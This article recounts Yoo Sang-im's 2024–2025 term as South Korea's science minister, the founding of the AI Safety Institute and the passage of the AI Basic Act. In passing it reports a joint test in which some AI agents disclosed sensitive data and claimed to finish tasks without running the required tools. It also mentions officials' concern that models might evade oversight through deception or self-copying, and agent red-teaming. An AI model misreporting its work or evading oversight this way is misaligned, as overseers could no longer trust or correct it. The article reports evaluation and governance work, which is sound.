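# Yoo Sang-im, South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT, 2024–2025: AI safety, the AI Basic Act and the drive to catch up

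## Who Yoo Sang-im is and what the minister took over

Yoo Sang-im (유상임) is a South Korean materials scientist who served as Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) from 16 August 2024 to 16 July 2025. The ministry leads the government's work on artificial intelligence. During his eleven months in office, the government opened an AI Safety Institute, a state body that studies and evaluates the risks of AI, and the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, South Korea's first comprehensive law on AI. Yoo came from outside the field of AI, and his first positions on it were largely those the ministry already held.

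### A career in superconductors

Yoo was born in 1959 and grew up in Yeongwol, in the eastern province of Gangwon. According to Seoul National University's faculty page, *Yoo, Sang-Im*, he earned a bachelor's degree (1982) and a master's (1984) in inorganic materials engineering there, then a doctorate in materials science at Iowa State University in 1992. He then did a year of postdoctoral work at Ames Laboratory. Some English-language biographies instead name the Ames Research Center, a NASA site in California, apparently confusing the two. The university lists Ames Laboratory, and The Asia Business Daily's *[Profile] Yoo Sang-im, Nominee for Minister of Science and ICT* identifies it as the US Department of Energy's laboratory.

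Yoo spent the next five years in Japan, first at the Superconductivity Research Laboratory and then at the Railway Technical Research Institute, and joined the Seoul faculty in 1998. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance when it is cold enough. The "high-temperature" kind that Yoo studied needs less extreme cooling than the older metallic kind, but it is a brittle ceramic that can't simply be drawn into wire. One solution is to grow a thin film of the ceramic on flexible metal tape, making a "coated conductor". Yoo worked on methods for depositing these films, which were intended for power cables, motors, transformers and magnetic resonance scanners. Other projects dealt with magnetic materials, solar cells and capacitors. The university's page on Yoo, whose newest entries date from 2012, gives totals of 22 patents and about 150 journal papers and does not include AI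 among the research interests.

Yoo had also been president of the Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics and of the Korean Ceramic Society, and had directed a materials research institute at the university. President Yoon Suk Yeol nominated him on 18 July 2024. The president's chief of staff, Chung Jin-suk, cited this academic leadership and Yoo's experience with government research programmes, according to *SNU professor Yoo Sang-im named new minister of science and ICT*, a Korea JoongAng Daily article reprinted by Daum. Chung expected the new minister to reform the research system.

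The obvious reason for that emphasis was that the government had just cut the national research budget by 15 percent, to 26.5 trillion won (about $19.7 billion). It was the first contraction in 33 years, and scientists were angry. Yoo told reporters that budget constraints had disrupted a big project of his own, but he called hard choices about research money inevitable and attributed much of the scientists' anger to poor communication. The next day, on the way to prepare for the confirmation hearing, Yoo was already worried about falling behind stronger countries and spoke of "restoring and securing technological sovereignty" while the great powers compete for technological dominance, according to DT Next's *South Korean Science Minister nominee vows to renovate R&D system*.

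### What the ministry controls, and how Yoo got the job

MLex's *South Korea names materials engineering professor as new science minister* (2024) describes the ministry's remit as science, information and communications policy, including AI. The plans that Yoo's successor announced on taking over show how broad that remit is in practice. They ranged from a national AI computing centre and a new supercomputer to basic research grants, cybersecurity, AI chips and the price of phone service, according to Financial News' *Bae Kyung-hoon, Minister of Science and ICT, Inaugurated* (2025). The executive can also send its own bills to the National Assembly, and the science ministry is the lead ministry on AI, according to APC, a network of civil-society groups that work on internet policy.

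The ministry's authority over AI had limits, and other ministries ran their own AI policies. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy authority, was the first Korean regulator to punish an AI company for breaking existing law. In April 2021 it fined ScatterLab for training the chatbot Lee Luda on private conversations without proper consent. In *A Tough Balancing Act*, Park and colleagues treat the case as a turning point in the country's debate about AI.

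A presidential committee was also about to be placed above the ministry. Kang Do-hyun, the vice minister in charge of digital policy, described the plan two days before Yoo Sang-im's nomination in an interview with Choonsik Yoo (2024), *South Korea's vice ICT minister talks AI with MLex*. The committee would make the main decisions on AI after consulting the agencies, which would continue their existing work. It was launched in September 2024 as the National AI Committee.

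The opposition had won the April 2024 parliamentary election by a landslide. Yoo could draft bills, fund projects and try to persuade lawmakers, but no AI law could pass without opposition votes.

Parliament has much less say over who becomes minister. The president nominates someone, and a committee of the Assembly questions the nominee in public and sends the president a report on the hearing. If no report arrives, the president sets a second deadline and can make the appointment once it passes. President Yoon appointed Yoo without a report, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Approves Appointment of Yoo Sang-im as Minister of Science and ICT*. After the hearing on 8 August 2024, Yoon asked for the report by the 12th, asked for it again by the 15th, and appointed Yoo on the 16th.

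Opposition members had withheld the report over family matters. They accused Yoo of registering a false address to get his children into particular schools, and questioned his eldest son's residence status. Yoo explained and apologised, but they called his answers inconsistent and demanded that he withdraw. He therefore began without the goodwill of the party whose votes any AI law would need, though none of the objections concerned AI policy.

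### What South Korea had promised at the AI Seoul Summit

Yoo also inherited international promises. On 21 and 22 May 2024, while the semiconductor engineer Lee Jong-ho was minister, South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to the first AI Safety Summit, held six months earlier at Bletchley Park in England. The Seoul summit produced two texts relevant to Yoo's work.

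Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). They praised the creation of public bodies such as AI safety institutes and declared a "shared ambition" to link them in an international network. Their proposed steps included sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and building tests and datasets together.

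The statement does not require signatories to found an institute. Kang nevertheless presented the ministry's plan to open one by the end of 2024 as a consequence of the summit. South Korea had hosted the summit and called for a network of institutes, so politically it could hardly join that network without one.

The second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), covers the dangers in more detail. In it, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU recognised that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, could pose severe risks. They said a model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, using manipulation and deception, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

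The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless mitigated. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, in the middle of Yoo's term. They also recognised that governments had a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of frontier models developed on their own territory. This mattered to South Korea because it is one of the few countries besides the United States and China whose companies build large models of their own.

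All of this states intentions, with no penalty for inaction. Park and colleagues argue that the same had been true of most international work on AI governance, which is why South Korea could take such an active part abroad without changing its policy at home. That policy was to promote the industry and let companies regulate themselves, with guidance and incentives from the government. Public anger over Lee Luda had made officials talk more about trustworthy AI, but by Park and colleagues' account it did not change that basic preference. The same ministerial statement also gave ample space to innovation, from computing resources for start-ups to low-power chips, so a minister could put growth first and still cite what was agreed in Seoul.

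### First positions on AI

By the end of July 2024, before the confirmation hearing, Yoo Sang-im had defended South Korea's "soft" approach to regulating AI and the arrangement in which the science ministry takes the lead, as Choonsik Yoo (2024) reported in *South Korean science-minister nominee supports soft approach in AI policy*. The soft approach relies more on voluntary principles and official guidance than on detailed legal duties. Yoo Sang-im also backed the proposed basic law on AI, on the understanding that it would mainly foster innovation.

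Yoo's answers closely match Kang's interview two weeks earlier, in which Kang called the bill a law for promoting innovation that contained "a minimum amount of regulation" and ruled out rules like the European Union's. Yoo had no record on AI and had probably learned the subject from the ministry's officials, so his answers are better evidence of the ministry's line than of convictions he brought to the job, though they do show that he saw no reason to depart from that line.

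The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Urgency of AI and Advanced Bio..."* covers the hearing on 8 August, where Yoo argued that AI and advanced biotechnology were too urgent for the preliminary feasibility study, the lengthy official review that large public research projects had to pass before starting. He also wanted more joint research with countries at South Korea's level or above, and named the United States, Europe, Japan and China as the real competition.

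Jo In-cheol, a lawmaker of the opposition Democratic Party, then raised the ethics of AI and the copyright problems of collecting training data. Jo also mentioned criticism that the country lacked a "control tower", the usual Korean phrase for a single coordinating authority. Yoo promised to unite the country's scattered AI research bodies around the science ministry. His plan for research was clear enough, but he did not address ethics or copyright.

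Jo then asked whether Yoo knew that a promotion-focused AI Basic Act had passed the standing committee. "I was not aware," Yoo said, adding that the matter needed careful consideration. The answer sounds damning because Yoo had already written to the committee that such an act was necessary, but how damning it is depends on which bill Jo meant.

It cannot have been a bill from the Assembly then sitting. That Assembly held its first public hearing on AI legislation only in September 2024, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024). Its science committee approved a merged bill on 26 November, according to the law firm Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Jo had his own bill, covered in The Asia Business Daily's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry*,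 but he had introduced it only that June.

The most likely candidate is an older bill that fits Jo's description. It passed the science committee on 14 February 2023, according to *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. The bill would have let companies develop AI without prior government approval, while setting ethical principles and some requirements for "high-risk" systems. It never reached a final vote and expired with the old Assembly at the end of May 2024, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*.

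If that is right, Yoo did not know about a committee vote held eighteen months earlier on a bill that had since failed. Yoo was only three weeks into the subject, and it would be unfair to treat this gap in background reading as ignorance of legislation then before parliament. But it does suggest that Yoo had endorsed the idea of a basic law without yet knowing much about why the last attempt did not succeed.

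### Eleven months, half of them under acting presidents

Yoo had been in office for less than four months when President Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. The Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended the president's powers. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. Lee Jae Myung of the Democratic Party won the election of 3 June and took office the next day. Yoo stayed on under Lee for another six weeks.

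Between December and June a succession of acting presidents ran the government. Ministers keep their posts when a president is suspended, along with the powers that ordinary laws give them. Work on the AI bill, for example, went ahead. On 17 December, three days after the impeachment, Yoo answered questions on it before the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The bill exempted AI for defence and national security, with the exempt systems to be specified by presidential decree. Kim Yong-min, a Democratic Party member, pointed out that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the martial law episode and asked whether the exemption could cover that kind of tracking. The committee passed the bill that day, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December.

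The caretaker government could still spend money on AI. In February 2025 Choi Sang-mok, then acting president, announced an investment of more than $700 million and a "national AI team" to build a Korean large language model, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*. But any extra spending needed the consent of the opposition-controlled Assembly, and an incoming government could rewrite any long-term plan. The AI Basic Act would take effect only in January 2026, so a successor would have to finish the detailed rules and work under them.

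Yoo's successor, Bae Kyung-hoon, took over on 17 July 2025. In sharp contrast to Yoo's arrival, both parties adopted Bae's hearing report the day after the hearing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Adopt Confirmation Hearing Report for Science Minister Nominee* (2025). Yoo had come to AI from materials science, but some scientists now worried that the new administration had too much of its expertise in AI, as Oh reported in *New science minister faces urgent tasks in AI, research and talent retention*.

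Policy on regulation changed less than the change of party might suggest. In 2024 the Democratic Party had put more weight on safety rules than Yoon's People Power Party did. But Bae had run LG's AI research arm and, as an expert at the Assembly's first hearing on the AI bills that September, had advised lawmakers to start with minimal standards and amend them later, according to The Korea Times.

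## The AI Safety Institute: a research body that supports companies

The AI Safety Institute was the only one of South Korea's commitments at the AI Seoul Summit that Yoo could carry out without a new law. His predecessor, Lee Jong-ho, had already decided to put it at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory headquartered in Daejeon, and told reporters so on 22 May 2024, after the summit's ministers' session. According to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), Lee said the country could not ignore public anxiety about AI and wanted closer cooperation with similar institutes abroad. Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the keynote, warned that if regulation succeeded everyone would lose because fewer people would have access to AI, an objection that did not apply to a body that only did research.

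Officials from Yoo's ministry visited the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan to study their AI safety institutes, and on 18 October 2024 the ministry presented its plan to a government committee on information and communications strategy, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute would be a unit of ETRI with offices in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul, and would have three research divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. Ten ETRI employees and some staff on loan from other institutions would run it at first, and the ministry planned to add about 20 people from 2025. From the start, one of the institute's three official goals was to help Korean AI companies make their products safe.

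On 12 November the ministry appointed Kim Myuhng-joo as director. Kim is a computer scientist at Seoul Women's University who specialises in information security and AI ethics, according to MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute opened on 27 November with eight people from ETRI, two fewer than planned. Kim expected to have 18 by January and about 30 eventually. The British institute, then a year old, had about 130 people and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won (roughly $140,000), according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, published the day the Korean institute opened.

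The institute's remit covers three kinds of risk:

- technical limits, such as malfunctions, bias and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact);
- human misuse, such as hacking, harmful information and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio;
- loss of control, which includes AI that copies itself, AI weapons and superintelligence.

The institute's web page *AI Safety Assessment* also repeats, almost word for word, the ministers' warnings in Seoul about weapons and the evasion of human oversight. The early money went to a more immediate problem, as the government had already set aside funds for work on deepfakes in 2025.

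### Why a research body and not a regulator

Yoo called AI safety "a prerequisite for sustainable AI development". The remark is incomplete, but there is a good argument behind it. If people come to distrust AI products, they will stop using them or demand harsher rules, and the industry had already experienced some of this in the anger over the chatbot Lee Luda. Developers can't remove dangers they don't know about, however, and Kim said in January 2025 that even AI companies do not fully understand the hidden dangers in AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. The state knew even less, and officials who have never seen a model tested are badly placed to write rules for one. A shared centre could build Korean-language tests and train specialists for all of them. Without it, Naver, Kakao and the ministry would each have to do this work alone or, more likely,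 would not do it at all.

The institute's lack of powers may even help, because a company has more reason to show its faults to people who can help fix them before customers notice than to an office that can fine it.

Kim described the job in more commercial terms, saying at the opening that the institute would help local companies reduce risks that might hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body" (The Korea Times, *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, 2024). Kim had just discussed with European officials whether companies that complied with Korean AI law might gain exemptions from European rules. If they could, a Korean safety test would be worth money to exporters. On the day of the opening, 24 organisations joined a research, policy and evaluation consortium centred on the institute. They included Naver, KT, Kakao, Seoul National University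 and the science university KAIST.

These two accounts of the institute agree when a fault hurts the company that made it. They conflict when the harm falls on someone else, or when publicity would hurt the company more than the fault does. For example, in an interview with the reporter Kim Dong-won, published as *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), Kim said that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by running programs or using online services, can harm people who never used them. These bystanders are not the developer's customers and have no seat in the consortium. A safety institute is most useful to the public in such cases, but its partners have the least reason to cooperate in them.

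### Access by invitation

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened. The Act provides for the science minister to establish or designate a safety institute, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). This gave the institute, which had been created by administrative decision, a basis in law but no power to make developers hand over a model before release.

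By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all of them already public. The ministry confirmed this to Money Today, whose *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) also found that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for inspecting a model before release. Testing a released model is still useful, because the developer can fix it and users can avoid it. But if a model can help people break into computer networks, those people may have it before the evaluators do. And if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies.

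The absence of legal powers does not fully explain this, since the US and British governments first got pre-release access to models by agreement with developers. Five companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were taking part in pre-release tests by a centre in the US Department of Commerce. The British institute had received OpenAI's latest model early enough to test it against a simulated company network before launch. Both governments also had more to offer developers, including large teams with a record of finding problems.

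South Korea tried the same route in 2026. The ministry signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind in April and another with Anthropic on 18 June, and the institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June. Lee Na-yeon set out the terms in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026). OpenAI and the institute would share testing methods and use the institute's Korean-language data to look for hallucinations and unsafe answers. The work with Anthropic was to include "red-teaming" of agents, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The agreements cover useful work, but no company had yet provided a model before release when the ministry answered Money Today seven weeks later.

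In the November 2026 interview with Kim Dong-won, the director acknowledged that the institute still had to secure access to models, and wanted to do so through both diplomacy and new rules. Companies, the director said, do not invite evaluators in just because the evaluators want to come. The director also repeated that the institute cannot approve or stop a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide.

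Kim could point to progress at home. The institute had assessed the safety of models in a government project to develop Korean foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. It had also helped check AI before Kakao and the National Assembly put it into use. The state sponsors the government project, so it can presumably make testing a condition of support, but it has no such leverage over foreign developers.

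### What the public gets to see

In January 2025, while Yoo was minister, Kim said the institute would keep its evaluation results confidential. Kim noted that institutions used different criteria and tools, and that there were no international standards yet. This reasoning has some merit, since a score from an immature test can mislead buyers and damage a company unfairly. But confidentiality also makes it hard for people outside the consortium to tell whether the institute has found anything.

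The ministry published the institute's first evaluation result on 29 December 2025, five months after Yoo left. Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 scored better on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models were well over a year old by then, though there may have been a technical reason for choosing them, such as similar size. The result favoured a founding member of the institute's own consortium, so it is little evidence that the institute would publish unfavourable results.

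In May 2026 it released a list of the 42 models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026, with their names and the categories of test but no detailed data. Lee Na-yeon reports that some in the industry suspect the authorities were reluctant to reveal how far Korean models, including those from the ministry's own project, lagged behind foreign ones. The sources are unnamed and the claim is hard to check. But there is a real conflict of interest, because the ministry oversees the institute and also promotes some of the models the institute tests.

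The first report with detailed results, from a joint test with Singapore's institute, came out on 15 June 2026. The testers gave AI agents ordinary instructions and checked how they handled sensitive data. Agents that did their tasks well did not reliably protect sensitive information, and could look up, pass on or disclose things they should not have. Some reported finishing a job without having run the tools needed to do it. These are serious faults, and the report is the best evidence so far that a small institute without legal powers can find and publish them. However, it identifies the models only as A, B and C, so companies choosing an agent cannot tell from it which products have these faults.

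Kim then promised to publish as much as possible from future evaluations, unless the company concerned refuses. Some model names may also stay hidden at a company's request. This is a large improvement on 2025, but it leaves the decision with the company, which has the most to lose from publication.

The ministry told Money Today in its defence that hardly any government publishes evaluations of commercial models. By its count, the United Kingdom had done so only twice, both times with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Australia and the EU never had. The ministry must be counting narrowly, because the same article describes a British report that an AI model completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts. But its broader point seems fair, since published results for named models are rare everywhere and South Korea does not look especially secretive compared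 with most of its peers.

The institute has also worked on joint tests with several countries. Nine members of the international network of safety institutes, including South Korea, took part in an exercise that the network published in July 2025. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and the British institute led one on cybersecurity, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rank them. That suits an institute still learning how to run such tests, and it can contribute Korean-language testing, which larger institutes can't easily supply. But the network seems to have slowed down since then. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later joint exercise by November 2026.

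### Six evaluators

The institute had expected a good 2026. Kim told Choonsik Yoo, for *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025), that it would use sharply higher funding to expand its capacity for testing. In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly's science committee, obtained the actual figures from the ministry and the institute. The evaluation office had seven people, one of whom handled law and standards, so six were doing the technical work. They had five servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to run large models, and rented two of those from a private cloud company. Kim Dong-won reported the comparison with other countries in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026):

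| Country | Staff | Budget, 2026 (won) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 billion |
| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | about 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31, due to reach 60 in 2026 | over 80 billion |
| United Kingdom | about 200, more than 100 of them technical | about 121.6 billion |

The staff figures are not quite comparable, since the Korean one excludes policy and research staff. Counting only technical staff, the British institute still has more than sixteen times as many. Lee's office said that five servers were too few to properly test the largest models or models without safeguards. The shortage gets worse as testing moves from questions and answers to agents, because evaluators have to run long tasks repeatedly. Kim has asked the government for a facility, cut off from outside networks, where companies could test such systems safely.

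Lee, the clearest named critic of the design that Yoo's ministry drew up, blames part of this on the institute's place inside ETRI. Lee argues that a unit of ETRI will struggle to hire specialists or to evaluate independently, and wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, with its own budget and control over appointments. That would probably help with hiring, given what the British pay. It would do less for independence if the science ministry still provided the money, and it would not by itself give the institute access to unreleased models. Kim would deal with the shortage by having specialised private companies do much of the testing, each in its own field, while the institute helped them reach an international standard.

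Funding is the plainer problem. The ministry's draft budget for 2027 allots 27.4 billion won to AI safety and trust, only part of which is for the institute, and 6.149 trillion won to computing, data and building models, a ratio of 224 to 1. Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party lawmaker, got these figures from the ministry, and Park Jong-jin reported them in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026). In 2024, the year the institute opened, the ratio was 36 to 1. The draft raises safety spending by 36 percent, but the gap has widened because spending on computing, data and models has grown far faster, mostly after Yoo left office.

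## The AI Basic Act: how lightly should it regulate?

The AI Basic Act has 43 articles, one of which covers the safety institute. Most of the others organise the government's planning or promote the industry. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list (2026) places nearly all the duties on companies in Articles 31 to 36, and investigations in Article 40. Yoo repeatedly assured companies that the government would apply these seven articles lightly, and told lawmakers that whatever the Act lacked could be added later.

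### From the first bill to the vote

The first bill dates from July 2020, according to *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* (2024), by the Korean newspaper Asia Economy. Ten more followed in the same term of the National Assembly, which produced a merged bill in February 2023 but never put it to a final vote. The ministry wanted the law to declare a principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civil-society groups protested, and in August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle. Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, attributes the bill's failure to this opposition.

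The next Assembly dropped the principle. It merged 19 bills, of which twelve came from the opposition, five from the ruling party and two from members of both sides, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The Act was therefore at least as much the opposition's work as the government's, and Yoo mainly added pressure to hurry. On 11 December 2024, eight days after the declaration of martial law, he urged the Assembly to pass it quickly for the country's sake. When the bill passed the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, the committee's chair took much the same view, that it should be enacted now and any gaps fixed by amendment. The full Assembly approved it on 26 December.

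The ministry wanted to promote AI, but it also wrote duties for companies into the law. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, reports that officials informally described these duties as a concession to win support from activist groups and progressive lawmakers. Park also thinks the ministry wanted authority over a new field before other agencies could claim it. In 2021 Park advised the ministry against copying the European Union, and later helped shape plans for amending the Act, so this account is not neutral. The first explanation fits the failure of the earlier bill well, but the second is harder to check.

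### What companies have to do

The strictest general rules apply to "high-impact AI", which can significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas where AI can qualify: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add more by decree.

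A company must check before launch whether its product is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to decide. If the product is high-impact, the company must manage the risks, prepare explanations of the results, protect users, assign people to supervise the system and keep records for five years. Assessing the effect on fundamental rights is voluntary, but public bodies give preference to products whose makers have done it (Shin & Kim, *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점*, 2026).

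Providers of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and must label the output. For ordinary output a machine-readable mark can be enough, but a deepfake needs a label that people will clearly notice. Providers need not give notice where the use of AI is obvious or only for a company's internal work. The categories overlap, so a company that builds a generative model and sells a loan-screening service based on it has both sets of duties.

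A third set covers only the largest models, those that meet all three of these conditions: training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), the model uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could affect people's fundamental rights widely and seriously. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the ministry.

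The threshold is ten times the European one, and the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, expects very few models to qualify. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, would abolish the threshold. In the Korean edition of its report, Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar (2025) argue that computing power is a poor guide to risk, and that the AI Safety Institute should test systems in use and publish the results. Computing power is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. Testing systems in use can find a danger only after people have been exposed to it, and the institute has only six technical evaluators.

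The penalties are small. The ministry can order a company to correct or suspend what it is doing. It can also impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to notify users, ignoring an order or, in the case of large foreign companies, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea. Such a fine would be trivial for Naver or Google, and even a start-up might worry more about the investigation.

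### Pass it now, keep it light

Yoo argued publicly that the country needed a basic law soon, and that a basic law did not have to settle everything. When asked in the judiciary committee about gaps in the bill, he answered that later bills should cover matters that needed their own laws, and that this was the whole idea of a basic law.

On 19 December, at an awards ceremony, Yoo said the Act would balance the growth of the industry with trust, according to Asia Economy's *Minister Yusangim* (2024). A year-end briefing four days later focused less on balance. Ministries would work together "from the standpoint of minimizing regulations as much as possible", and the enforcement decree, which sets the detailed rules, would follow the same principle, according to Asia Economy's *Minister Yusangim of MSIT*. Yoo said he hoped the Act and its detailed rules would become the global standard, and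 that with rules "neither excessive nor insufficient", South Korea could be the world's number one in AI law.

On 7 April 2025, at his first major public event after the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon, Yoo Sang-im again promised minimum regulation in the decree and announced meetings that week with the people it would affect, according to Choonsik Yoo (2025) in *South Korea's AI decrees to have minimum regulations, minister reaffirms*.

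The case for this approach is reasonable. The country had already waited more than four years for a complete law, and detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months would soon be out of date. A decree is also easier to revise than an Act because it doesn't need a vote in the Assembly. The weakness is that the approach sets no date for what it leaves until later. Once the Act had passed, the people asking for stronger protections had lost most of their bargaining power, because the ministry no longer needed their support to pass it.

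The hope of setting a world standard has mostly gone unfulfilled so far. Japan's AI law of 2025 relies on guidance and cooperation rather than penalties. Canada's bill, from which the Korean Act took the term "high-impact", expired in January 2025, and that November the European Commission proposed postponing its own high-risk rules by up to 16 months. Other governments have moved towards the lighter regulation Yoo wanted, but there is little sign that they copied South Korea. However, in October 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called South Korea a reference case for global regulation, according to Shim Jae-min (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS sells AI services and has an interest in mild rules, and it praised South Korea for devoting the first year to guidance instead of punishment.

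### Two matters left for later

The exemption for defence and national security was the clearest test of "later laws". Kim Yong-min, the Democratic Party member who had asked whether it could cover the tracking of lawmakers, objected that leaving the definition to a presidential decree could exclude almost anything. Kim suggested treating defence AI as high-impact instead. Yoo replied that defence could have its own legislation if necessary, according to The Asia Business Daily.

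Yoo had a point about weapons, since an army can't reasonably publish its risk plans. But Kim was worried about surveillance at home, two weeks after a president had sent troops against the Assembly. A promise of future legislation did not address this worry, because the exemption would apply from the Act's first day and the government would decide its scope. A basic law could have included a narrower exemption, such as one limited to military operations.

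Jeong Hyang-mi, who headed the culture ministry's copyright bureau, asked the same committee to make developers of generative AI disclose a list of their training data. The request was modest, since it covered only a list and not the data itself. Without such a list, a writer or illustrator has little chance of finding out whether a company has used their work. Kim Hyun, another Democratic Party member, called the request unacceptable and unnecessary, because special provisions in other laws take precedence over the Act. That only helps if another law requires disclosure. Yoo did not discuss the merits. He said that Han Duck-soo, then acting president, had settled the matter that morning, and that Jeong had apparently not gone through the proper hierarchy.

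Lawmakers have amended the Act since, but none of the main changes deals with defence or training data.

### Too heavy, too light, or aimed at the wrong people

At an Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, which Yoo attended, Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, said the support measures should start on time but the duties should wait for two to three years. Park argued that South Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into practice, and that starting with the regulations could burden the whole industry. Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* also reports that Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, was concerned that nobody could be sure what counted as a "significant" impact.

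Start-ups raised a more concrete problem with the ministry that April. If a film studio used a small company's AI video-editing software, the company would have to tell the studio about the AI, but the studio might have no duty to tell the audience. The start-ups feared they would still be liable if the studio removed the label. They wanted the duty to fall on whoever was closest to the audience, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. This was a reasonable request that a decree or guideline could meet. It is a better argument for clear rules than for a long delay, since companies will not learn much about where the limits are while nobody applies the rules.

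Civil-society groups, including the progressive lawyers' association Minbyun and the Institute for Digital Rights, argued that the Act was already too weak and wanted some uses of AI banned outright, as in the EU. In April 2025 they asked the ministry to widen the high-impact category, add safeguards and let people they had recommended take part in the drafting, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). When the ministry opened its draft decree for comment that November, civil society called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry still said it would damage competitiveness, Sangeun Lee (2025) reported in the newspaper Hankyung.

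Min's legal criticism is harsher still. The draft delayed the fines, added no new areas to the high-impact list and excused many companies that use AI if the developer had already met its obligations. Min concluded that the framework was "largely an empty shell" and expected the privacy authority to do the real regulating. That is plausible where personal data is involved, since the authority punished ScatterLab in 2021, but less plausible for an unsafe medical device or a model that helps people attack computer networks.

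People on both sides of the argument also object that the Act does little to protect those affected by AI decisions. Suppose a large company uses a start-up's hiring software and rejects an applicant. Under the ministry's reading, the start-up has duties and must protect the large company as a "user", but the applicant doesn't count as a user. The Act calls such people "affected persons", but by Sangchul Park's account only the impact assessment protects them, and it is voluntary.

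Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights told Kim Seong-i (2026), in *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, that this is the Act's greatest flaw, because it exempts the hospitals and employers that use AI on people. Park wants less general regulation than Jang does, but agrees that the law should protect anyone whom AI may harm. Park adds that a large customer usually has more control over how it uses the software than the start-up that made it, and can protect itself by contract. The flaw is probably real, since two critics who disagree about how much to regulate both see it. It also makes the Act's light regulation uneven, because some of the duties that the ministry lifted from companies using AI fell on developers, including small ones.

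### Fines on hold

The ministry had planned to finish the decree by the end of June 2025, but it was still not final when Yoo left office in July. At his confirmation hearing on 14 July, Bae Kyung-hoon, the nominee for minister, supported revising the Act to suspend the fines before they took effect, according to *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision* (Choonsik Yoo, 2025). On 1 September, the Human Rights Commission urged caution about any postponement.

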